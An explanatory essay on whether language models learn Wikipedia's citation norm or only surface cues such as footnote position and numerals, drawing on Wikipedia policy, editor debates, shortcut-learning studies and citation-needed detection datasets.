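# Do language models learn when a claim needs a source, or only what sourced text looks like? Evidence from Wikipedia

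## What is the difference between a citation norm and its markers?

One of the core rules for Wikipedia's volunteer editors is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check any statement against a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain that something is true may not add it until a reliable source has published it, and some kinds of statement also need their source cited right beside them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, which normally include Wikipedia. Their training data therefore tends to include the rule, years of argument about it, and many sentences that editors wrote while trying to follow it. A model could learn from all this which claims need a source and why, or it could learn only what sourced text looks like. The two are hard to tell apart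 because they mostly lead to the same answer in ordinary articles.

An inline citation is a source placed beside a statement, usually as a numbered footnote at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Wikipedia's inline citation page contrasts it with a general reference, which sits near the end of an article and belongs to no particular statement. An editor who thinks an unsourced statement should have a source can add the words "citation needed" after it in small raised type. According to Wikipedia's "citation needed" information page, this tag is a request to other editors and never an improvement to the article in itself. A May 2024 copy of that page gives the number of articles with tagged statements as 520,608. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) gives a figure of a little over 350,000 for February 2019.

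The tag is probably at least half a year older than the 2006 date usually given for it. McDowell and Vetter (2022) give that date in *Wikipedia and the Representation of Reality*, as does the English Wikipedia's article about the tag. But the article also credits the template (the reusable snippet of code that produces the tag) to a user called Ta bu shi da yu, and cites a version of the template page from 15 June 2005.

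The *citation norm* is the rule about which claims need a source, and the reasons for that rule. A *marker* is a visible sign that editors leave in a text about its sourcing, such as a footnote number or a "citation needed" tag. A *surface cue* is a feature of wording or position that tends to accompany markers, such as a numeral, the verb "claimed", or a position outside the article's opening section.

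The sentence "Most people have 5 digits on each hand" contains a numeral, and numerals often come with footnotes, but the norm doesn't require a source because nobody would seriously dispute the claim. An editor once demanded one anyway, according to an essay on over-citing reprinted in The Signpost (2022), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors. The norm does require a source for "The mayor knew the bridge was unsafe before it opened," an invented example. A reader would want to know how anyone could tell, and if the mayor is alive, the sentence could do real damage. Yet it has no number, quotation marks or reporting verb to suggest that it needs a citation. A footnote or tag after either sentence would be a marker, whether or not an editor had a good reason to add it.

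The citation norm helps to produce the surface cues, which is a large part of the reason the two are hard to separate. Redi and colleagues measured how strongly various features correlated with citations in featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors have formally judged to be among its best. Position was by far the strongest feature, with a correlation of −0.62 between being in the opening section and having a citation. The strongest words on their list, "say" and "underline", reached only 0.11. The norm helps to produce the pattern for position, because editors may leave a claim in the opening summary without a footnote if the body of the article cites a source for it. Numerals are a similar cue, because editors think that statistics need sources. A model that relied on such cues would often be right, partly because the norm had shaped the text it learned from.

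### Why equal scores can hide different rules

Shortcut learning means getting the right answers in training from a feature that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows elsewhere, because it relies on the grass. As a toy example, the researchers also trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape.

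At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by location, or counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures of the original kind could have revealed which rule the network used. Machine learning researchers usually run this kind of test, splitting one dataset at random into training and test data. To tell the rules apart, they need a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the test data.

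The same thing can happen with citations. Suppose a test contains 100 sentences from Wikipedia, and a model scores a point whenever it correctly predicts whether editors gave the sentence a footnote. A model that applies the norm perfectly loses 10 points, because editors overlooked some claims and footnoted others that didn't need it. A model that applies only surface cues also loses 10 points, but on different sentences. Both score 90, yet they disagree about 20 sentences, and the mayor's sentence could easily be one of them.

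McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that models with nearly equal test scores can have learned very different things. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of a final layer and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy had only partly learned what the task was meant to teach. The ordinary test did not reveal these differences between the copies.

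Language models newer and larger than BERT may still have this problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that more recent models also rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter to score well. For GPT-4o and Llama 4 this remains a guess, because the researchers could not confirm what data those models were trained on. The study did not cover reasoning models.

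### Four abilities

"Knowing when to cite" involves at least four skills, and a model could have some of them without the others.

One task is predicting where editors put markers. Researchers usually call this citation-needed detection, and they take the correct answers from Wikipedia itself. Sentences with a footnote or a tag count as needing a citation, and all others count as not needing one.

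Cite-worthiness is the degree to which a statement calls for a source, whether or not it has one. To compare their neural network with Wikipedia editors, Redi and colleagues removed the footnotes from featured articles, asked editors which sentences needed a citation, and scored the answers against the original footnotes. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, individual editors averaged 0.77 and the network 0.90. The editors lost most of their points by asking for citations where the article had none. The network probably scored higher because it had learned where footnotes fall in featured articles, while the editors judged need, as they had been asked to. Its score is therefore not good evidence that it understood Wikipedia's rule better than the people who maintain it.

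Redi and colleagues treated explaining why a sentence does or doesn't need a citation as a separate task. They drew up 13 reasons, eight for citing (the sentence is a quotation, contains statistics, makes a controversial claim and so on) and five for not citing (it is common knowledge, for instance, or the article cites the same claim elsewhere). Their models did much worse at this task. The better of two versions had an F1 of 0.52 at picking out sentences that needed a source because they were direct quotations, and 0.20 for statistics. Some of the drop must be because this task had more categories and far fewer labelled examples, so the scores do not prove that the network hadn't learned the reasons. They do show that a model can predict footnotes well and still explain them poorly. Wikipedia editors can also ask for a source without saying why, because the reason field in the citation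 needed tag is optional. The researchers went through more than 200,000 entries in that field and found that editors often used it for something else, such as reporting a broken link.

The last ability is applying this judgement in one's own writing. A model may correctly answer that the claim about the mayor needs a source, then write a similar claim in an essay without citing a source. To avoid this, it has to identify, unprompted, that the claim needs a source, and then find one that supports it, soften the claim, or drop it.

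An experiment on a related skill, deciding when to search the web, suggests how a cue can take over at this stage. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents (language models that can use tools) on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agents could search the web or run Python code, and the training rewarded only correct final answers. In one version, the researchers put a meaningless tag reading "REFERENCE" in front of every factual question. They later put the same tag in front of school mathematics problems, where searching is useless. The search rate was 1.2% without the tag and 21.3% with it. In another version, where the tag imitated an entry in a web index, the rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

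Accuracy hardly changed (89.2% without the "REFERENCE" tag, 86.4% with it), so someone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the problem. The agents picked up the false link for searching even though they had learned to search well, but they did not pick it up for running code, where they had made little progress. The set-up was small and artificial, and deciding to search is different from deciding to cite. Still, a model that adds footnotes faces a similar choice at every sentence, and a grader who checks only whether the answer is correct will not correct bad choices about when to cite.

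### Habits without reasons

A model may learn what editors habitually do without learning why they do it, which is more than learning the cues but less than learning the norm. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew a related distinction between habits and social rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) explains that both are regularities of behaviour, so counting how many people conform will not distinguish them. A group has a rule only if its members also treat the pattern as a standard, meaning they criticise people who depart from it and regard the criticism as justified. For example, if men in a congregation take off their hats by rule, they will think that a man who keeps his on ought to remove it.

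On Hart's account, people can accept a rule out of deference to tradition or because they want to do as others do. The citation norm requires more, because it includes the reasons for the rule. A model could therefore apply the rule, and even correct others who broke it, without knowing what the rule is for.

A model that had learned the editors' habits would do far better than one that had learned only surface cues. It would have picked up that accusations against officials usually carry footnotes, however plain the wording, so it would cite a source for the sentence about the mayor. But it would make mistakes when a habit conflicts with the reason behind it. For example, editors do not normally cite a source for a film's plot in the article about that film, presumably because anyone can check the plot against the film itself. In a lawsuit over whether one film copied another, the parties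 dispute the plots, so a reader of an account of the case needs references to particular scenes. A model that followed the habit would omit those references, even though the reason behind the habit calls for them.

In earlier research cited by Redi and colleagues, Forte and colleagues found that editors add citations mainly to protect text they expect other editors to remove. A model that copied this behaviour would learn which sentences editors dispute. Those overlap with the sentences readers most need to check, but a doubtful claim in an article nobody argues about could go uncited for years.

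### What a model with only the cues would write

When writing its own text, a model that had learned only surface cues would add citations to safe claims and leave plainly worded doubtful ones without a source. An answer about the bridge might have a footnote for the bridge's length in metres but none for what the mayor knew. This is worse than placing footnotes at random, because a reader who sees the small facts carefully sourced may well trust the accusation too.

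It is not obvious how far real models behave like this. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people and 11 language models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence should get a citation. Ten of the models were more likely than people to choose sentences that editors had tagged as needing a citation, by up to 27% in relative terms, and Ando and Harada attribute this to the models' training data. That could mean that the models reproduce where editors put tags, but it could equally mean that they share the editors' norm more closely than members of the public do. All 11 models were less likely than people to choose sentences with numbers, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that had simply learned that numerals go with footnotes.

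## When does Wikipedia say a claim needs a source?

Everything in a Wikipedia article must be verifiable, but only some of it needs an inline citation. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in spring 2024, requires one for four kinds of material: quotations, material whose verifiability someone has challenged, material that someone is likely to challenge, and contentious material about people who are alive or have recently died. A reliable published source must exist for everything else, but the article does not have to name it, so a sentence with no footnote can comply with the policy. A more recent version of Wikipedia's guideline on citing sources keeps the test of "challenged or likely to be challenged".

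Policies have the most authority among Wikipedia's rule pages. Editors should generally follow guidelines too, though they can make exceptions. Essays, which the community has not thoroughly vetted, give the views of one or more contributors. Because the sourcing policy leaves a lot open, much of the practical detail comes from essays, which editors are free to ignore.

The four kinds of material need citations for different reasons. Quotations need a source partly so that Wikipedia credits other people's words. The guideline also covers close paraphrase, which has no quotation marks as a cue. In an example from Wikipedia's essay on when to cite, an editor who finds "The sky is usually blue" in a book and writes "The sky is often the color blue" should add a footnote, even though nobody doubts the claim. Contentious claims about living people need a source because they can cause harm. Under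 the policy, editors should delete unsourced ones immediately rather than tag them. If editors do this, the most damaging unsourced claims disappear without being tagged, so a model that learns from tags will rarely see them.

Whether someone has already challenged a statement depends on the article's history. The same sentence could appear in two articles and need a footnote in only one, because an editor questioned it there last year.

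### Predicting a challenge

Most ordinary sentences fall under the clause about material that someone is likely to challenge. Editors can't apply this clause from the sentence alone, because they have to guess how other people will react. According to Wikipedia's essay on material likely to be challenged, editors should cite a source if their experience suggests that a statement has more than a 50% chance of being challenged in good faith, whether by deletion, a tag or a comment on the article's discussion page. Below 50%, the citation is optional.

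The essay doesn't specify a number of readers or a period of time, and the answer depends heavily on both. If one reader in a thousand would challenge a statement, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 50% at 693 readers. A popular article may get that many readers in an hour and an obscure one in a year. Taken literally, the test would require a footnote for almost everything in popular articles and for very little in obscure ones. Editors presumably don't calculate this and instead ask something vaguer, such as whether a reasonable reader would want to know where the claim came from.

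Under Wikipedia's essay on verifiability challenges, an objection counts as a challenge only if someone claims in good faith that no reliable source could verify the material. Complaints about neutrality, writing style or level of detail don't qualify. If someone deletes a sentence without explanation, other editors have to work out the probable reason and treat the deletion as a challenge if it seems to be about accuracy or verifiability.

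Adding a tag is one way to challenge a claim, so a model that predicts where editors will put tags is doing something close to what this clause requires of a person. Success at this task fits both readings of what models learn, because the predictions could come from understanding why readers would doubt a claim or from training on many tagged sentences about similar things.

Under the policy, an exceptional claim also needs several high-quality sources rather than one. Warning signs include surprising claims that mainstream sources don't cover, claims that contradict the prevailing view among specialists, and reports that someone spoke against an interest they used to defend. A claim's wording gives little sign that it is exceptional. "The union's president welcomed the pay cut" differs by only one word from "The union's president welcomed the pay rise", and only someone who knows what unions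 usually want would see that the pay cut needs better evidence.

### What can go without a footnote

Editors have set out the exemptions in the guideline and in essays, not in the policy itself. Most cover claims that nobody is likely to object to or whose source the reader can already find.

Editors can leave footnotes out of an article's opening section where the body supplies them, but quotations and controversial statements should have a citation even there, particularly if they concern living people. According to the essay on when to cite, there is no exception specific to openings. Openings tend to have fewer footnotes because they make more general statements, which attract fewer challenges.

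This exemption works only if the body covers what the opening says, and often it doesn't. *How Grounded is Wikipedia* (2026), a study of biographical articles, found that about 22% of the claims in opening sections had no support in the body. Some of those claims may have had their own footnotes. Still, a learner that assumed claims in the opening never need a source would exempt many that the rule was not meant to cover.

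According to the essay on when to cite, plot summaries do not need a source either, although citing the particular episode or issue can help if the work is a serial or if other editors suspect that the summary contains interpretation.

The same essay exempts two kinds of common knowledge. The first is what the average adult recognises as true, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The second is what people familiar with a topic recognise as true, such as that a computer's processor is the part that executes instructions. A statement can also go without a footnote because a nearby one supports it. A single citation can cover a paragraph that draws on one source, unless the material is particularly contentious. An article that has cited a source for the fact that elephants are mammals need not cite it again each time the paragraph repeats the fact. The guideline does not allow repeated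 facts to go uncited in this way in lists and tables.

### Must anyone cite that the sky is blue?

Editors have long argued about the exemption for common knowledge. The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022) reprints "You don't need to cite that the sky is blue", an essay that 91 editors have worked on since 2007. Much of their complaint is that some editors demand sources for statements they dislike rather than statements they doubt. They imagine someone who decides that the sky is aqua, gathers colour charts and spectrographic analyses to prove it, and insists on equally scholarly sources for "blue". They argue that aqua should not get more prominence in the article merely because it has sources.

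They also object to reviewers who treat a missing citation as a fault in itself, writing comments like "the end of paragraph 3 is uncited" without explaining why that is a problem. Even the criteria for "good articles", a quality grade below featured articles, require inline citations only for the kinds of statement they list, such as statistics, published opinions and counter-intuitive claims.

Other editors replied with an essay called "You do need to cite that the sky is blue". Another essay on the same side, Wikipedia's page on citation underkill, gives reasons for citing that apply even to a statement nobody should doubt. Readers may wrongly conclude that a statement without a footnote has no source, and editors may take it for original research (Wikipedia's term for claims and conclusions that no reliable source has published) and delete it.

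What counts as obvious also depends on the reader. In October 2022, editors discussed this on Wikipedia's verifiability talk page (*Verifiability/Archive 77*). DonIago asked how people without technical training could know that unreferenced technical material was accurate, and suggested that the rarer the knowledge, the more urgently it needs a reference. Andrevan had the opposite worry, and described someone who had tagged and then deleted statements about radio antennas that any knowledgeable person would have found obvious. Specialists and beginners read the same articles, so both have a point. The exemption for knowledge within a subject suits specialists, but beginners have the most need of the policy's promise that readers can check any statement.

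### A footnote for every sentence

An editor twice proposed that Wikipedia require a reference for every sentence, except obvious ones such as "the sky is blue", and the community rejected the rule both times. The same editor wrote Wikipedia's essay on why most sentences should be cited twice. The argument for the rule is mainly about what later editors do to a paragraph, rather than how doubtful each sentence is.

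In the essay's example, three sentences describe the size of the sun, the size of the moon and the heat of the sun, with one footnote at the end to a book about the sun. If an editor splits the paragraph after the second sentence, the first two sentences become a paragraph with no source, which anyone may delete. If an editor adds a source about the moon to the second sentence, that source will seem to cover the size of the sun as well. And if someone inserts an unsourced sentence just before the footnote, readers will assume it came from the book.

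The author also gives a real case from text about the Polish general Tadeusz Kościuszko. Both sentences of a new paragraph had a footnote to the same source. Editors merged the paragraph with the next one and then removed the footnotes, presumably as excess. After another edit split the paragraph again, a reviewer complained that part of it was unreferenced. Finding and restoring the citations took ten minutes.

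The main argument against adding more footnotes is that they make text harder to read. The guideline on citing sources illustrates what to avoid with a parody about elephants in which a footnote follows almost every other word. The essay reprinted in The Signpost adds that a citation is meant to guide readers to a source, and that citing several sources for one point starts to look like an attempt to win an argument. The present compromise lets editors cite more than the policy requires, so a footnote after an undisputed sentence may be there only because an editor expected someone to rearrange the paragraph.

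### Deleting text that nobody doubts

The October 2022 discussion began when an editor called Valereee complained that an experienced colleague had been deleting statements because they had carried a "citation needed" tag for too long, without doubting them or looking for a source first. Valereee had found a source for one deleted passage in under two minutes.

Wikipedia's policy lets editors remove any material that lacks an inline citation, and whoever wants to restore it must supply one. But the policy also advises editors to consider tagging the material as an interim step, and to state their concern that a published source may not exist.

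Valereee mainly argued that deleting unsourced text makes the problem harder to fix. A reader who sees a tag can look for a source, but once the text is gone, only someone who knows the subject well will notice the gap. StarryGrandma, who works on scientific topics, worried about the many accurate articles that people wrote when textbook material did not seem to need references, because Wikipedia has too few experts to defend them all.

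Jayron32 replied that people who want to keep a statement must source it, and that a few days would be too short a time to do so but years were more than enough. Blueboar accepted that losing easily sourced text was annoying, but thought it better than leaving possible errors in place, especially since anyone could restore the text with a citation. Crossroads added that misinformation in Wikipedia can spread elsewhere.

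Aquillion took a middle position. Editors who challenge a statement need not search for sources first, and a gut feeling is reason enough, but they need some reason other than the missing source. Otherwise, the policy would simply require a citation for everything. This seems the best reading of the text, since the phrase "likely to be challenged" would have no purpose if everything uncited were open to challenge. In practice, however, editors can still delete a statement only because it is uncited. WhatamIdoing, who disliked the practice, pointed out that attempts to forbid it had never won enough agreement, so editors remained free to delete even the statement that human hands normally have five digits.

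Editors in the discussion also disagreed about what a tag means. Valereee often tagged statements without having any concerns about them, while DonIago took a tag as a sign that someone had found the statement problematic. Under the definition in the essay on verifiability challenges, Valereee's tags are not challenges, because Valereee did not think the statements unverifiable. But the essay also lists adding a tag as a common way to make a challenge. The same two words appear to later readers, and in a model's training data, whether or not the editor had concerns about the statement.

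### "Verifiability, not truth"

The policy once set the threshold for including something in Wikipedia as "verifiability, not truth". The slogan is no longer in the main text, but the principle remains, presumably because strangers can't settle a disagreement by each insisting they are right, but they can all look up a source.

Critics think the slogan made errors acceptable. Wikipedia's essay on verifiability and truth blames this approach for false statements that entered articles because a reliable source had published them, and proposes "verifiability and truth" as a replacement. Wikipedia's essay on verifiable but not false material similarly argues that five reliable sources repeating a mistake do not justify repeating it in an article. In practice, the two sides disagree less than the slogans suggest, because the policy allows editors to agree to leave out a sourced statement.

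A claim can need a source even when it is probably true. A model that asked for sources only when it suspected an error would accept the claim about the mayor and the bridge without one if it believed the mayor was guilty. Wikipedia's norm requires a source whether or not the mayor is guilty, because readers have no other way to check.

### When the footnote is in the wrong place

In the same 2022 discussion, several editors described colleagues who judged text by where the footnote numbers were. In Carter's example, from the article on A-ca-oo-mah-ca-ye, someone had deleted the second half of a paragraph because the only footnote came after the first half. The cited source also contained the deleted information, but four years earlier Carter had put the footnote in the middle of the paragraph when it should have gone at the end. Valereee had often seen similar deletions. Someone splits a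 paragraph, the half without the footnote looks unsourced, an editor tags it, and another eventually deletes it.

These editors judged whether a statement was supported by whether it had a footnote. A note in the policy defines support differently: a source directly supports a statement if it contains the information explicitly. The note adds that this doesn't depend on where the citation is, or even on whether the article has one. An editor who sees no footnote number at the end of a sentence may have a good reason to move a footnote there, but can't conclude that the sentence has no source.

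Carter also warned against the opposite mistake, trusting a sentence because it has a footnote. Donald Albury reported often finding citations that did not support the text. *How Grounded is Wikipedia* found that about 30% of the claims it checked in the bodies of biographies had no support in their publicly accessible sources.

Even editors who know the rule well have practical reasons to rely on footnote numbers. DonIago thought it unrealistic to expect someone cleaning up articles to read every existing citation in case one of them covered an unsourced sentence. An editor can spot a number in a second but may have to visit a library to check the source. Under the policy, editors can also delete an uncited statement fairly freely, but once someone has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who removes the statement must explain what is wrong with it. Models learn from text that these editors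 have edited.

### One sentence in several settings

Suppose an article contains the invented sentence "The bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks." In the body of the article, it probably needs a footnote, since a reader might ask which inspectors found the cracks and who reported it. In the opening section, it doesn't need one if the body cites the inspection report. It also doesn't need one in the middle of a paragraph that is based entirely on that report and has a footnote at the end, but it would need its own if someone moved it elsewhere.

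Whether a claim needs a source can depend as much on the audience as on the claim's position. An article for engineers could leave "Steel can crack under repeated loads" uncited because they already know it. In a general article about the closure, where the sentence helps explain who was at fault, some readers would want a source.

If an editor adds "although the mayor had known about them for a year", the new claim could harm the mayor, so it needs its own citation wherever it appears, including the article's opening. The inspection report is enough only if it contains that information. To decide all these cases correctly, a model would have to judge who might dispute the claim and whom it could harm. It would also have to check the rest of the article, and sometimes its editing history, for an existing source.

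## How well do tags and footnotes record the norm?

Researchers use tags and footnotes as labels because experienced editors don't have time to judge the thousands of example sentences that a program needs to learn from. The simplest rule labels a sentence as needing a source if it has a footnote and as not needing one otherwise. Most of this work uses featured articles, because editors review them closely and the criteria for featured status include inline citations, so a missing footnote there is more likely to be a decision than an oversight. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, and treats citations that people have added as a gold standard.

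### One sentence, three labels

Sentences that share a footnote are hard to label with this approach. Suppose "The bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks" is in the middle of a paragraph based on the inspection report, with one footnote at the end. Baigutanova and colleagues would label the sentence as not needing a source, because it has no footnote of its own. Redi and colleagues would exclude it, because they use an uncited sentence as a negative example only if its whole paragraph has no citation. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, would label it as needing a source, because they noticed that footnotes often cover neighbouring sentences.

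All three choices are defensible, because the sentence needs a source but not its own footnote, and a yes-or-no label can't record both. But the choice greatly changes the data. In English featured articles, Baigutanova and colleagues counted 511,614 of about 1.19 million sentences (43%) as not needing a source, while Quaremba and colleagues counted 20,824 of about 1.16 million (less than 2%). Quaremba and colleagues left out opening sections, which explains part of the gap, but those sections are too short to explain most of it.

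The simplest rule, which labels a sentence positive only if it has a footnote, may also create a surface cue. If editors often put one footnote at the end of a paragraph, the last sentence is labelled positive and the others negative. The Wikimedia tool receives the sentences before and after the one it is classifying, or a blank where there is none, so it could learn to recognise the ends of paragraphs.

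Quaremba and colleagues checked 540 of their labels by hand against the original pages and found every English and German label in the sample correct. But they counted a label as correct if it followed their rule, so a label could pass even if the editors had forgotten a footnote.

### Thirteen reasons

Footnotes and tags also don't record why a claim needs a source. Editors had filled in the tag's reason field too inconsistently for Redi and colleagues to rely on it. Instead, the researchers read the sourcing rules of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias, which they condensed into 28 rules. They also asked 36 editors to judge sentences from featured articles with the footnotes removed and to explain each decision in their own words. This produced their list of 13 reasons:

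| Reasons to cite a source | Reasons not to |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation or close paraphrase | Common knowledge |
| Statistics or data | In the opening section, with a source elsewhere in the article |
| Surprising or potentially controversial claim | Plot or character of the work the article is about |
| Someone's subjective opinion | Already cited elsewhere in the paragraph or article |
| Someone's private life | Other |
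| Technical or scientific claim | |
| Historical or general fact that is not common knowledge | |
| Other | |

Most of the listed reasons for citing are kinds of content. "Statistics", for example, doesn't explain why readers need a source for a number, so a model that predicts this label may have detected only a numeral. The list also has no entry for claims that another editor has already challenged, although Wikipedia's policy requires a source for them.

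In a second round, 35 English-language editors chose from this list. They thought 255 sentences needed a source and 80 didn't. For roughly 80% of the 255, their reason was that the sentence contained a historical fact, a direct quotation or a scientific claim.

Redi and colleagues then gave 166 of these sentences to paid online workers with no particular knowledge of Wikipedia, who mostly chose the same reasons as the editors. In one of the four published examples of disagreement, editors chose "historical" for a sentence about an act of Congress that set how much silver the Treasury had to buy, while workers chose "statistics". In another, workers chose "quotation" for a sentence with quotation marks that editors had called historical. In a third, workers chose "historical" for a sentence that reported an argument without quotation marks, which editors had called a quotation. The researchers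 attribute the disagreements to sentences that contain several kinds of claim at once. The workers may also have relied on visible signs, since they saw each sentence without the surrounding text. Four examples are too few to tell, but the question matters because the workers went on to label the 4,000 sentences that Redi and colleagues used to teach a model the reasons.

### Asking editors to judge again

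If footnotes recorded the norm perfectly, editors who saw the same text without footnotes would ask for sources in the same places. In Redi and colleagues' test, editors scored 0.77 overall. They scored 0.978 on sentences that originally had a footnote, but only 0.608 on sentences that had none.

The researchers call both figures F1 scores, but both could be F1 scores only if more than nine in ten of the sentences had footnotes. The figures make more sense as the share of each group that the editors labelled correctly. If so, the editors asked for a source for about 39% of the uncited sentences in some of Wikipedia's best articles.

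There are at least three possible explanations, and the test can't distinguish between them. Redi and colleagues suspect that the editors were being cautious because they were judging unfamiliar articles in an interface that encouraged quick decisions. The editors also couldn't see whether a footnote at the end of the paragraph already covered a sentence, because all the footnotes had been removed. Or the articles may have lacked sources they needed. The first two explanations would make the footnotes a better record of the norm than the editors' answers, and the third would make them a worse one.

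Redi and colleagues favour the footnotes in featured articles because several people write each article, often with knowledge of the subject, and may discuss individual citations at length before it gets featured status. This is a good argument for trusting those footnotes more than a tag from one hurried volunteer, but it holds only if people in those discussions add footnotes because claims need them.

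### Footnotes as a defence

Editors add many footnotes to protect text from removal. *Information Fortification* (Forte, Andalibi and colleagues, 2018), a study of edit logs, interviews and documents, links this habit to controversy, some natural and some manufactured. A reader's summary of the study on AcaWiki gives the review process as an example of manufactured controversy. A footnote in a featured article may therefore be there only because a reviewer asked for it.

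Defensive citing follows the norm, which covers material that someone is likely to challenge. But it can give two equally doubtful claims different labels if only one is in an article that people argue about.

Editors also tend to add footnotes late. Chen and Roth (2012), in *The dynamics of referencing in Wikipedia*, followed 5,434 English articles through their first 240 revisions. Editors added very few references at first, then more as the articles grew and attracted more activity. Those who added references also tended to edit the article more often and to make longer contributions. Chen and Roth did not study motives, so they couldn't say whether these editors were supporting their own text or answering objections.

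Chen and Roth excluded from their sample about half of the 10,930 articles that had reached 240 revisions, because those articles had no references. Under the simplest labelling rule, every sentence in them would count as not needing a source. The label can also change while the sentence stays the same. A claim about a bridge closure might be labelled as not needing a source in one copy of Wikipedia and as needing one in a copy from three years later.

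### What the tag counts measure

"Citation needed" tags look like better evidence, because each one records someone's decision about a particular statement. The number of tagged articles grew from more than 350,000 in February 2019 to more than 550,000 by September 2025, according to Baigutanova and colleagues.

The total can rise even if Wikipedia's sourcing isn't getting worse, because editors may add tags faster than others deal with them, and a growing encyclopedia has more text to tag. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) found that sourcing improved from 2010 to 2020. The study used a classifier to pick out the sentences that need a citation, then scored each article by the share of those sentences that had none. If the classifier picks 50 sentences in an article and 30 have footnotes, the article scores 40%. The score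 fell by 20 percentage points over the decade, and by the end more than half of the sentences that needed a citation had one.

The two trends cover mostly different years, so they don't contradict each other. The second relies on a classifier that Redi and colleagues trained on editors' footnotes, so it isn't an independent check on those footnotes. If editors rarely cite some kind of claim that needs a source, the classifier may not flag such claims, in which case the score won't count their missing citations.

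Tags and footnotes also follow different patterns. Position was the strongest cue in featured articles, but when Redi and colleagues used tagged sentences as their positive examples, it was not among the top five features, and the strongest correlation of any feature was only about 0.05. They point out that editors sometimes tag statements in article openings too. A model trained on footnotes and a model trained on tags could therefore learn different surface cues, even though both sets of labels are meant to record the same rule.

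### Sources at the end of the article

German Wikipedia shows how much a label can depend on where editors put their sources. Baigutanova and colleagues measured the share of sentences with a citation in featured articles in ten languages. The median was between 0.40 and 0.57 in nine of them, but only 0.23 in German. The researchers found that editors of the German articles often list literature at the end without tying it to particular sentences.

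A reader can still check a claim against those books, although it takes longer. The simplest labelling rule nevertheless labels the claim as needing no source. The Wikimedia tool also takes each sentence's language as an input, so it could learn that German sentences follow a different pattern. That would help it predict German footnotes without helping it identify which German claims need a source.

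More careful rules fail in German too. Quaremba and colleagues describe a six-paragraph section on rivers and other waters in the article about Augsburg. Its only citation is in the last paragraph and seems to support all six, but their rule labels every sentence in the first five as not needing a source. They considered extending the citation backwards to cover the whole passage, but a citation at the end of a section doesn't always support everything before it, and the only way to be sure is to check the source.

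Even a citation beside the claim may be hard to use. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (Harder, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) reports 37,269 book citations in the 5,000 most viewed English Wikipedia articles of 2014. Of these, 8.4% had an invalid ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book, and 11.8% had no ISBN. These figures overstate the problem, because readers can often find a book by its title. Still, researchers who use footnotes as labels would normally count all these citations the same way.

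### Unmarked claims in ordinary articles

Featured articles are a tiny and unusually tidy part of Wikipedia. To test their models on other articles, Quaremba and colleagues collected 100 claims from random articles in each of six languages. They balanced each set by marker, so about half the claims counted as needing a source and half came from paragraphs with no citations. Because ordinary articles often lack references, they then corrected the labels by hand. The corrected English set had 14 claims that didn't need a source and 85 that did.

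An even split would have put about 50 claims in each group, marked and unmarked, and only 14 claims ended up as "not needed" after the corrections. If every correction moved a claim from "not needed" to "needed", about 36 of the 50 unmarked claims, or roughly seven in ten, needed a source. Quaremba and colleagues don't give this figure; it is inferred from their totals. If they also moved some marked claims to "not needed", the true share is higher, because those claims are among the 14 and fewer unmarked claims could have gone without a source.

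The sample is so small that, allowing for chance alone, the real share could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The same calculation gives higher figures for the other five languages, from 78% in Italian to about 96% in Azerbaijani. The corrections also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who may have asked for too many sources, as the Wikipedia editors perhaps did. Even so, the estimates would have to be far off for most unmarked claims in ordinary articles to need no source.

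Wrong labels distort test results as well as training. After the labels were corrected, the English model's score rose from 63% to 87%, but a model that marked every claim as needing a source would have scored 86%.

### A missing tag is missing information

If a sentence has neither a citation nor a tag, an editor may have decided that it was fine, or had doubts but not bothered to add a tag. Or perhaps nobody has read it critically. The sentence looks the same in each case, so the missing tag is not evidence that anyone approved it.

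Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, treat cited sentences as positive examples and uncited ones as unlabelled. In positive-unlabelled learning, a program has some examples that are known to be positive, while the rest could be either. The method starts with an ordinary classifier that estimates the probability *f* that a sentence has a footnote. The next step is to estimate *c*, the share of sentences needing a source that actually have one, by averaging *f* over sentences with footnotes. The probability that an uncited sentence needs a source anyway is then

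*w* = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (*f* / (1 − *f*)).

Suppose *c* is 0.6 and the classifier gives an uncited sentence a 50% chance of having a footnote. Then *w* is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.5 / 0.5), or about 0.67. A second classifier is trained on the sentence twice, once as a positive example with weight 0.67 and once as a negative example with weight 0.33. Wright and Augenstein also turned the unlabelled sentences most likely to be positive into full positives, until the share of positives matched their estimate of the true share.

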